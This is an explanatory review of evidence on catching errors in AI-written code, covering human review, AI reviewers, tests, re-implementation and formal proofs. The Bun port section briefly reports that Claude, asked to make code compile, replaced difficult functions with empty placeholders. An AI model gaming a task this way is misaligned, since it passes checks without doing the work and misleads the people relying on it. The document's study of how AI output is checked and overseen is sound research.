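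Participants found and corrected the error in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks they got wrong, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the code is right.

Time spent on a task was a better predictor of whether participants resolved the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into correcting the error, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes of reading would have helped. Advanced Python programmers also resolved more of the errors than beginners (57% compared with 17%), although there were only seven and six people in those groups. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results are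 a concern for research, where many people who use agents have had little training in programming.

Outside the laboratory, people may read even less. In a survey of 116 people reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% said they read every line of generated code before running it, and 20.7% said they had a colleague review it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most experienced programmers have probably done the same with code written by people, so this last figure doesn't show that AI code is worse.

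### Is automation bias to blame?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less than one otherwise would. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research, which distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by keeping an unsuitable z-test because it was in the model's recommendations. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag, for example by never looking for duplicate patients because the output didn't mention any.

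Other fields, including aviation and medical diagnosis, provide good evidence of this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. According to the research in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can help when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but otherwise they may increase over-reliance. Checking a long program is rarely easy, so a model's clear explanation of its code could make a reviewer less careful.

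If reviewers trusted AI more than people, they would judge the same code more kindly when they thought AI was involved. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether disclosing AI use biases reviewers in either direction. In the experiment, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each piece came with a short message stating whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior, with both details assigned at random.

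The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author's competence, but they gave the same code lower ratings when it was labeled as a junior colleague's work.

The researchers measured opinions and the number of comments, but did not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. They also didn't check whether every participant had noticed the AI label. Of the participants, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves, so the result may not apply to people who are less used to it. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

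Two other experiments found signs of extra caution. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four vulnerabilities. They then told the participants that a person had written one patch and AI the other, although language models had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the information. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code. The participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The study did not measure whether they found more errors.

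A belief that AI writes better code than people is therefore a doubtful explanation for missed errors. But automation bias doesn't require that belief. People may stop checking a tool because it has usually been right, and an experiment with labels can't detect that. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining the AI's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

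The same effect may have appeared in their main experiment. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

### One hour with the paper and the code

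Scientists who review an agent's research have to check its claims as well as its program. In November 2026, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues tested how much of this checking people can do in an hour (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026). They generated a research paper about a project in which an agent had built models to predict the effects of mutations on proteins. They then altered the paper so that some of its claims misrepresented the code or the logs.

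Four reviewers received the paper and the code. Another four also received the saved record of the agent's work and an AI audit tool that could search that record and answer their questions.

| Result | Paper and code only | With the record and audit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reported problems per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

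The four people without the tool reported 21 problems between them, one of which was an inserted error. Some of the other 20 may have been real faults that nobody had inserted.

Each group had only four people, so one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the averages considerably. All the inserted errors were misreported claims, such as a result in the paper that differed from the agent's files, so the experiment can't show how well people find a faulty join or a wrong filter in the analysis itself. The comparison may also have been unfair to the first group, because people who had only the code couldn't have detected an error that contradicted only the logs. Queen and colleagues built the audit tool themselves, so an independent test would be valuable.

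*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

### Twice the output, twice the reviewing

Even an organisation with experienced reviewers can produce more code than they can read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. According to the December 2026 version of the paper, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase, as the researchers estimate that it raised output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.09.

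The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
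| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticise, but unless they spent more of their day on reviews, they had half as much time for each change.

Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with other changes. When He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The decline in human review therefore seems to result more from the growing workload than from misplaced trust in AI.

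Even with lighter review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who adopted AI. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden increase in changes bad enough that the company had to withdraw them.

A falling share of reverts among pull requests is weak evidence that the code was correct. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and the team may fix it with a new change instead. The share can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Their comparison of AI-written and other pull requests recorded whether each one was itself a revert, so it can't show whether the reverted code was AI-written. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to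 maintain.

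## How many of the errors can AI reviewers catch?

In an October 2026 benchmark, the best AI reviewer found 72% of the known bugs in changes to public software projects. In a harder test the following month, every AI reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests. AI reviewers also flag correct code, and they tend to miss errors that depend on knowledge the code doesn't contain.

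An AI reviewer is a language model asked to look for errors in code. The simplest kind reads only the changed lines. A review agent can also open other files, search the project's history and run the code. The reviewer returns either a list of findings, usually ranked by severity, or a verdict to accept or reject the code.

### Why recall means little on its own

An AI reviewer can catch more faulty code just by flagging more code, including correct code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026) describes tests of CrossAudit, a system in which one model checks another's work. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 110 faulty and 150 correct Python functions eight times each. Counting only the findings serious enough to block the code, it caught about 4% of the faulty functions and flagged 3% of the correct ones. Counting every finding, the same reviews caught 59% and flagged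 34%.

Asking a reviewer repeatedly has a similar effect. CrossAudit's usual reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, blocked 10.7% of the faulty functions in a single reading. Over eight readings, it blocked 30.0% of them at least once, but also 16.0% of the correct functions. These faults were harder to catch than average because all the functions had already passed a first set of tests.

False alarms take time to investigate, and they can do damage if they lead someone to change correct code. In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2026) says that an AI reviewer called Sashiko caught about half of a set of bugs that human reviewers of Linux had missed. Another reader replied that this would be no improvement if convincing false alarms led developers to introduce even more bugs. Paf had not yet seen the tool wrongly insist that something was a bug, but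 one user's experience is not enough to establish how often it raises false alarms.

### Known bugs in real projects

CRBugBench, the benchmark introduced in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects and 800 from two large code collections at one company. Each one introduced a known bug. In about half of the public cases, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the project accepted the change. In the others, people noticed it only later, so the researchers had to work backwards to the change that caused it:

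1. Find a pull request that fixed a reported bug.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
3. Look up which earlier pull request had last changed each of those lines, and choose the one responsible for the largest share.
4. Have a language model discard cases where that pull request had not caused the bug, for example because it had only reorganised the code.

The researchers checked 40 of the bugs in the benchmark by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

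Each review agent saw the project as it was at the time, without internet access or any hint that there was a bug. It succeeded if a majority of three language models judged that the known bug was among its first five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs in the public projects. Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had also caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

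Much of this improvement came from longer lists. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and Opus 4.6 only about two. If only the first finding in each review counts, the share of bugs found rose from about 36% to 42%. The other findings may have been real bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes. CRBugBench can't show which, because it measures only recall and contains no changes known to be free of bugs.

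The researchers also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and Opus 5 together catch 82.1%. The 50% figure follows from the benchmark's design, because the researchers took half of the bugs from human reviewers' comments, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 is a better reviewer than a person. The more useful result is that Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

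Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's code (it is unclear whether this means percentage points). Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the gap. The models also hadn't been trained on the company's code, whereas they may have memorized some public bugs and their fixes. A laboratory's unpublished analysis code resembles the company's code in both respects, so the lower results are probably the better guide for researchers.

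Bugs in large changes were harder to find. The odds of finding a bug fell by about 41% for each one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. The odds were 2.6 times as high for a bug visible in the changed lines as for one that required knowledge of other files, the project or the program's runtime behaviour. An early data-cleaning step that wrongly affects a later statistical model is a bug of the second kind.

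Agents running six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only about 8% of them running code. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition that contradicted both a comment in the code and the description of the change. A z-test labelled "t-test" could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

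### Patches that had already passed the tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured false alarms as well as misses. The researchers gave AI reviewers 90 patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. They classed 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and their own checks of the results.

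Three models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the whole project, write their own tests and run them. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, but it accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%). It rejected only two of the 35 correct ones.

Someone who relies on such a reviewer needs to know how many of the accepted patches are wrong. That depends on how many were wrong to begin with:

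share of accepted patches that are wrong = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − f))

Here w is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, a is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepts, and f is the false alarm rate. The stronger tests rejected 16.7% of a larger collection of Django patches that had passed the original tests. At that rate, 1,000 patches would include 167 wrong ones. Opus 5.5 at high effort would accept about 76 of those and 785 of the 833 correct ones, so 8.8% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

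| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Accepted patches that are wrong, if 16.7% were wrong before review | The same, if 50% were wrong before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 37 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 12.5% | 41.6% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 8.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | 9.7% | 34.9% |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | 10.3% | 36.5% |

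The best reviewer therefore roughly halves the share of wrong patches, from about one in six to one in eleven. A review costs only about 12 cents with Opus and less than one cent with Haiku. But if half of a researcher's programs were wrong to begin with, about a third of those the reviewer approved would still be wrong.

These rates may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. A language model made that judgement, and Shen and colleagues recommend that a person repeat it. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs this kind of AI review on every change, so they had no obvious interest in making the reviewers look bad.

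Opus also seemed to remember many of the official fixes. Given only the problem descriptions, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the fixes, not counting lines that the descriptions already contained. But when its memory of the fix was decisive in the review, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. The difference may be due to the difficulty of the patches, but a wrong patch could also be easier to accept when it resembles a familiar fix.

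### Scientific code, results and data

In the CrossAudit studies of scientific work, fixed checks and a language model caught different errors. A fixed check is an ordinary program that applies a rule, for example that every number in a report must match the number in the file it came from.

In the study of code, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to steps of SciCode problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed them without seeing any tests. Of these solutions, 81 failed SciCode's tests and 150 passed, though some of the 81 may be correct because the benchmark has faults. In a single reading, the reviewer flagged 61.7% of the solutions that failed and 19.8% of those that passed. Over eight readings, these figures rose to 72.8% and 36.0%.

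If one step in ten were wrong, a single reading of 1,000 steps would flag about 62 of the 100 wrong steps and 178 of the 900 correct ones. Only about a quarter of the warnings would be correct, so a scientist might soon stop reading them.

The wording of the task also affected what the reviewer flagged. Its instructions originally began with the whole research problem, although each program was meant to solve only one step. Over eight readings, the reviewer flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because they did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step as the task instead, false alarms fell by nearly half, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. A researcher who asks for a review of one function should therefore say what that function is supposed to do.

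The study of reported results began with 74 correct programs and reports, and the researcher made a faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. The study of data used 140 clean tables and 140 faulty ones, each with a single type of fault, such as mixed units or duplicated rows.

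| Faulty material | Caught by fixed checks | Caught by the model | Clean items the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that disagreed with their files | 49 of 49 | Not measured separately | 12 of 74 |
| Wrong numbers repeated consistently | 0 of 25 | 23 of 25 | The same 12 of 74 |
| Data tables | 92 of 140 | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The fixed checks flagged no clean reports or tables. But they missed every wrong number that was the same in all the files, because they only compared the files with one another. The model usually caught those errors by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 correct verdicts rested on faulty calculations.

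In the data tables, the model noticed some faults that no fixed rule covered. One table gave the average radius of three atoms as 1.6 picometres, although their radii differed by 135 picometres. The model pointed out that this was impossible. The average was in ångströms, a unit 100 times larger. But the model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled. A one-line program can reliably find a duplicate among 120 rows, and is better suited to the task than a model reading them. Together, the model and the fixed checks caught 112 of the 140 faulty tables.

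Eight of the 12 supposedly clean reports that the model flagged contained a mistake that the researcher had made while preparing them, such as a wrong unit label. This leaves four unjustified flags in 74. Only language models judged whether findings were sound. The programs and tables were also small, so the results may not carry over to a long analysis with millions of rows.

### Scientists' ratings of AI reviews

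Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a scientific paper, so it's impossible to measure recall. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, instead asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents with models from late 2025. The agents could read the supplementary files and the code, which was available for 74% of the papers.

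| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. This may be partly because the instructions limited each agent to its five strongest points, while the human reviewers had no limit and often included small corrections.

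One criticism shows what reading the code can add. A paper on simulating molecules presented its method as usable without supervision. An AI reviewer found that the code passed a matrix to a standard equation solver without checking whether the matrix was suitable. The reviewer ran the solver on an unsuitable matrix, and the program stopped with an error. Few human referees would have had time to try this. But the ratings cover criticisms of every kind, so they don't measure how accurate the agents were about code.

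About 26% of the AI criticisms were absent from the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. Kim and colleagues also found recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers, including unfamiliarity with a subfield's methods and losing track of material spread over many files. Both would matter when reviewing a long analysis program.

### Does AI help people find more errors?

In the largest experiment in research on whether AI helps people find errors, teams assisted by AI did not outperform teams working without it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study and find errors in its code or data. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to do everything through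 ChatGPT without reading the paper or code themselves. The events took place between February and November 2024, so the result comes from older models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Average per team | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims) as teams with ChatGPT. The difference in minor errors could have been due to chance. AI saved no measurable time, although participants from the AI-assisted teams said it had sped up their work. Those from the AI-led teams said the opposite.

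The result for major errors is less certain than the averages suggest. In a simple comparison, the difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), though the evidence was stronger after adjusting for differences between the teams and events. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups, so the finding may not apply to other software. All kinds of team did poorly, missing on average about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about.

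It's also unclear why the teams with ChatGPT found fewer errors. They may have relied on it too much. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), reported that assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors. In the 2026 version, the teams that used it less found fewer errors, and the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore offers little support for that explanation.

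Much better tools are now available. ChatGPT could run Python code in 2024, but these studies used Stata or R. The AI-led teams had a success rate of 37%, whereas Claude Code got 93% of results right in 2026 when it reran a different set of social science studies. Opus 5's results on CRBugBench also suggest that a current model would point people to more real bugs than GPT-4o did.

A better AI reviewer doesn't necessarily help a person find more serious errors. In a 2025 experiment by Tufano and colleagues, AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but no more serious ones. The reviews also steered the developers' attention. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the developers didn't save any time or feel more confident. If the AI's list leaves out a serious error, a person who works through the list may have less time left to find it.

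The small DiscoveryAgent experiment had more encouraging results, though the group with the AI audit tool also had extra records. It is plausible that current AI tools help people find errors in analysis code, but the 2024 trial, which is still the stronger experiment, suggests the opposite.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps most if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors will escape both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% will still escape, and the second review will add only false reassurance. The same applies when one model writes code and another checks it. If both have learned the same wrong rule, the reviewer will approve the writer's mistake.

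Zietsman (2026) tested in March 2026 how many errors AI reviewers catch when only someone who knew the field would recognise them. Four AI reviewers checked five short functions five times, and each function had one planted error. The reviewers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Amazon Q, which runs on an older Claude model.

One function checked the order of diagnoses in a medical record but allowed an external cause, such as a fall, to be the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. All four reviewers missed this error in every run. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Only Gemini caught the swap, and it did so in every run. All five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped values as the official rule, perhaps because larger aircraft would seem to need bigger reserves.

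These experiments are very small, and Zietsman chose errors that were likely to expose the problem. In an earlier round with textbook programming mistakes, Claude found all five in every run. The results therefore don't measure how common shared blind spots are, but they show that a reviewer can be confidently wrong every time it is asked.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may help, as Gemini's success with the fuel reserves suggests, but there is little evidence that this solves the problem. In the CrossAudit study of scientific code, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 26% of the defective steps it had written, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught 73% of them. But Haiku is a small model, and it wrongly flagged only half as many correct steps as Terra did, so the gap may have more to do with ability and reluctance to flag steps than with a tendency to miss its own errors.

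CRBugBench more directly compares repeated reviews by one model with reviews by different models. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs in a single review. Combining three of its reviews raised this to about 61%, while combining reviews by three different models from two companies gave about 60%. Both combinations cost roughly three and a half times as much as a single review. Mixing models brought no clear benefit, although the model that merged the reviews may have discarded some correct findings.

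The study of scientific papers also found that two criticisms by different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for criticisms by different human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers may therefore raise a much narrower range of points than three scientists would.

A more direct remedy is to give the reviewer the missing knowledge. In Zietsman's first attempt at testing specialist rules, the descriptions inside the functions stated the correct rule, so Claude only had to compare the code with them. Zietsman then removed the rules to make the test meaningful. A researcher can do the reverse by telling the reviewer about the laboratory's private conventions, which no model could learn from public training data. For example, the researcher can explain that 999 means a missing answer or that a patient may appear in several rows.

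## What can tests, re-implementation and proofs establish without reading every line?

Tests, second implementations and proofs can rule out many errors in a program that nobody has read in full. Each method compares the program with a reference, such as a plausible range, a known answer, another program or an exact description of what the code must do. An error goes undetected if the comparison doesn't cover it or if the reference contains the same error. The methods below run roughly from weakest to strongest, though a weaker method can catch an error that a stronger one misses.

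### Row counts and range checks

The cheapest checks are lines that stop the program when the data look wrong. Suppose a study uses a year of daily rainfall from 40 weather stations. The researcher knows that there should be 40 × 365 rows, and that the region has never had more than 500 mm of rain in a day:

```
assert len(data) == 40 * 365
assert data["rain_mm"].between(0, 500).all()
```

The first line catches lost days and joins that duplicate rows. The second catches negative values, blanks and missing-value codes such as 999. Neither would reveal that one station reported in inches, because 20 mm of rain would appear as 0.8, which is a plausible reading in millimetres. Such checks would also have passed the data in the retracted lung trial, because swapping the two groups changed neither the number of patients nor the range of any variable.

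### Simulated data with a known answer

A researcher who doesn't know the true answer for the real data can invent data for which it is known:

1. Choose a true answer, for example a difference of 3 units between treated and untreated animals.
2. Generate data with the same structure as the real data, including repeated measurements and missing values.
3. Run the whole program on the invented data without changing it.
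4. Repeat this several hundred times with new random data. The estimates should average about 3, and about 95% of the program's 95% confidence intervals (the ranges it reports around its estimates) should contain 3.
5. Repeat it with a true difference of zero. About 5% of the runs should be significant at the 5% level.

The repetition matters because some errors do not change the estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 cells from ten mice, only about one in seven of the t-test's confidence intervals would contain the true difference.

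A simulation contains only the complications that someone thought to include. If every simulated patient has one record, the program may recover the right answer and still fail on real patients who have several. The program can also recover the simulated effect perfectly when the study should have estimated a different effect.

### Properties that must hold

Even without any known answer, a researcher often knows how the output should respond to a change in the input. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. The researcher runs the program, alters the data, runs it again and compares the results. For a trial that estimates a treatment's average effect on blood pressure, adjusting for body weight, the alterations could be:

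| Change to the data | What should happen to the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the patients | Nothing, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| Swap the labels "treated" and "control" | It keeps its size and changes sign |
| Convert all weights from kilograms to pounds | Nothing |
| Enter every patient twice | It stays the same, but its margin of error shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 |

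Shuffling would probably have exposed the dependence on row order in the programs that Cui and Alexander collected.

A wrong method's output can still change as expected when the input changes. Morey's mislabelled z-test and the correct t-test would both pass all four tests. The swapped groups in the lung trial would pass too, because swapping the labels again reverses the sign as expected, even though the original sign was wrong.

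### Comparison with a trusted program

A trusted program can supply the expected output for as many inputs as the researcher likes. For example, a researcher who has a model write a faster survival analysis can compare its results with those from R's established survival package on the same patient data. Two correct programs can still give different results. By default, R and Stata treat patients with identical event times differently, so their hazard ratios can differ slightly.

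Random inputs are useful because they reach cases that nobody would think to test. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an AI-written interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language. Its developers compared it with the standard Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches all turned out to be known edge cases.

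Comparing generated code with a trusted program checks only the steps that both perform. Recomputing a hazard ratio in R, for example, can confirm the value for a given table of patients, but not that the table contains the right patients.

### The Bun port

The largest public example of this method is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude do the translation in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days. The change added about a million lines, far too many for one engineer to read carefully. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

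Bun's existing tests largely replaced line-by-line reading as the check on its translation from Zig to Rust. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner accepted the translation only after every test passed on all six supported systems, and he checked that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. This mattered because at one stage Claude, when asked to make the code compile, had replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders.

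Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner also read much of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

The tests and reviews still missed errors. By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code put a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks a condition. Rust removes this kind of assertion from the version it builds for the public, and the step disappeared with it. The developers' own version worked. (Python has a similar trap, because it skips "assert" lines if someone runs it with the optimisation setting "-O".)

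In another case, Claude left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Nineteen faults is few for a program of this size, but these are only the ones people had noticed about two months after the change. Automated testing with random inputs later led to about 15 more fixes in the parts of Bun that read source files, though Sumner doesn't say how many of those faults were new.

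Bun is an encouraging example for a researcher who wants to translate an old Stata script into Python, because the researcher can run both scripts on any data and compare the results. It is much less relevant to a new analysis. Bun's developers could run the Zig version to settle what the Rust version should do, but a researcher studying a new drug has no earlier program that gives its true effect. A translation checked only against the original can also copy the original's mistakes. The Rust version of Bun reproduced an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and a translated script would reproduce a faulty join in the same way.

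### A second implementation

When there is no trusted program to check against, a researcher can have a second program written and compare the two. The person or model that writes it should receive the raw data and the written method but not the first program. Comparing intermediate results, such as the number of patients after each filter, shows where the programs start to differ. It also catches two errors that cancel out in the final result.

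Independent implementations of the same algorithm may not agree. Samsonau cites a 1997 paper in which Les Hatton compared such implementations. Their results agreed to six significant figures at the start of processing but to only one by the end. With so little agreement, the results of two programs can differ by ten percent or more, and a user with only one of the programs would not find out.

Two programs can agree and both be wrong, so how much their agreement supports a result depends on whether they tend to fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile defence problem. After each program had passed 200 tests, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

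The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Several students mishandled the same awkward cases because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they had copied from one another.

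The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. As in the earlier example of two reviewers, two checks that each find 60% of all errors leave 16% if their misses are independent. Now suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to both, for example because the written method itself is wrong. To find 60% of all errors, each check must then find six sevenths of the visible ones. If the checks are independent on those, the share that escapes both is:

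0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)² = 0.314, or about 31%

| Number of checks | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |

The third check is nearly useless in the right-hand column. A researcher would gain more there from a different kind of check, such as asking a colleague who collected the data whether the method makes sense.

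Language models probably share more errors than Knight and Leveson's students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were not programming tasks, but mixing models from two companies also brought no clear benefit on CRBugBench.

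### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones tested. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, in a language that a computer can process. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step. Because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, someone has to read the specification but not the proof.

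Suppose a program turns counts of animals into the proportion of each species. If its specification requires only that the proportions are never negative and add up to 1, a proof would establish this for every possible set of counts. But a program that ignored the counts and gave each species an equal share would also satisfy the specification. To exclude that program, the specification must require each proportion to equal that species' count divided by the total.

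Proofs used to be impractical for ordinary software. They have historically taken years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). It describes a project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of code from 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and check whether it crashes. A fuzz test can show only that a program survived the inputs tried, whereas Claude proved that the code would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, at 239 points where such tests enter the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks.

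OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, perhaps because it counts more of the project's material. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, some of them serious vulnerabilities. A proof attempt can therefore be useful even when it fails, because the step that can't be proved may point to a real fault.

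The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions in the test programs. They assume a simplified computer that runs one task at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and they don't cover faults in real hardware. The main limitation for research is that a library could pass these proofs and still return the wrong number without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that logic bugs, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

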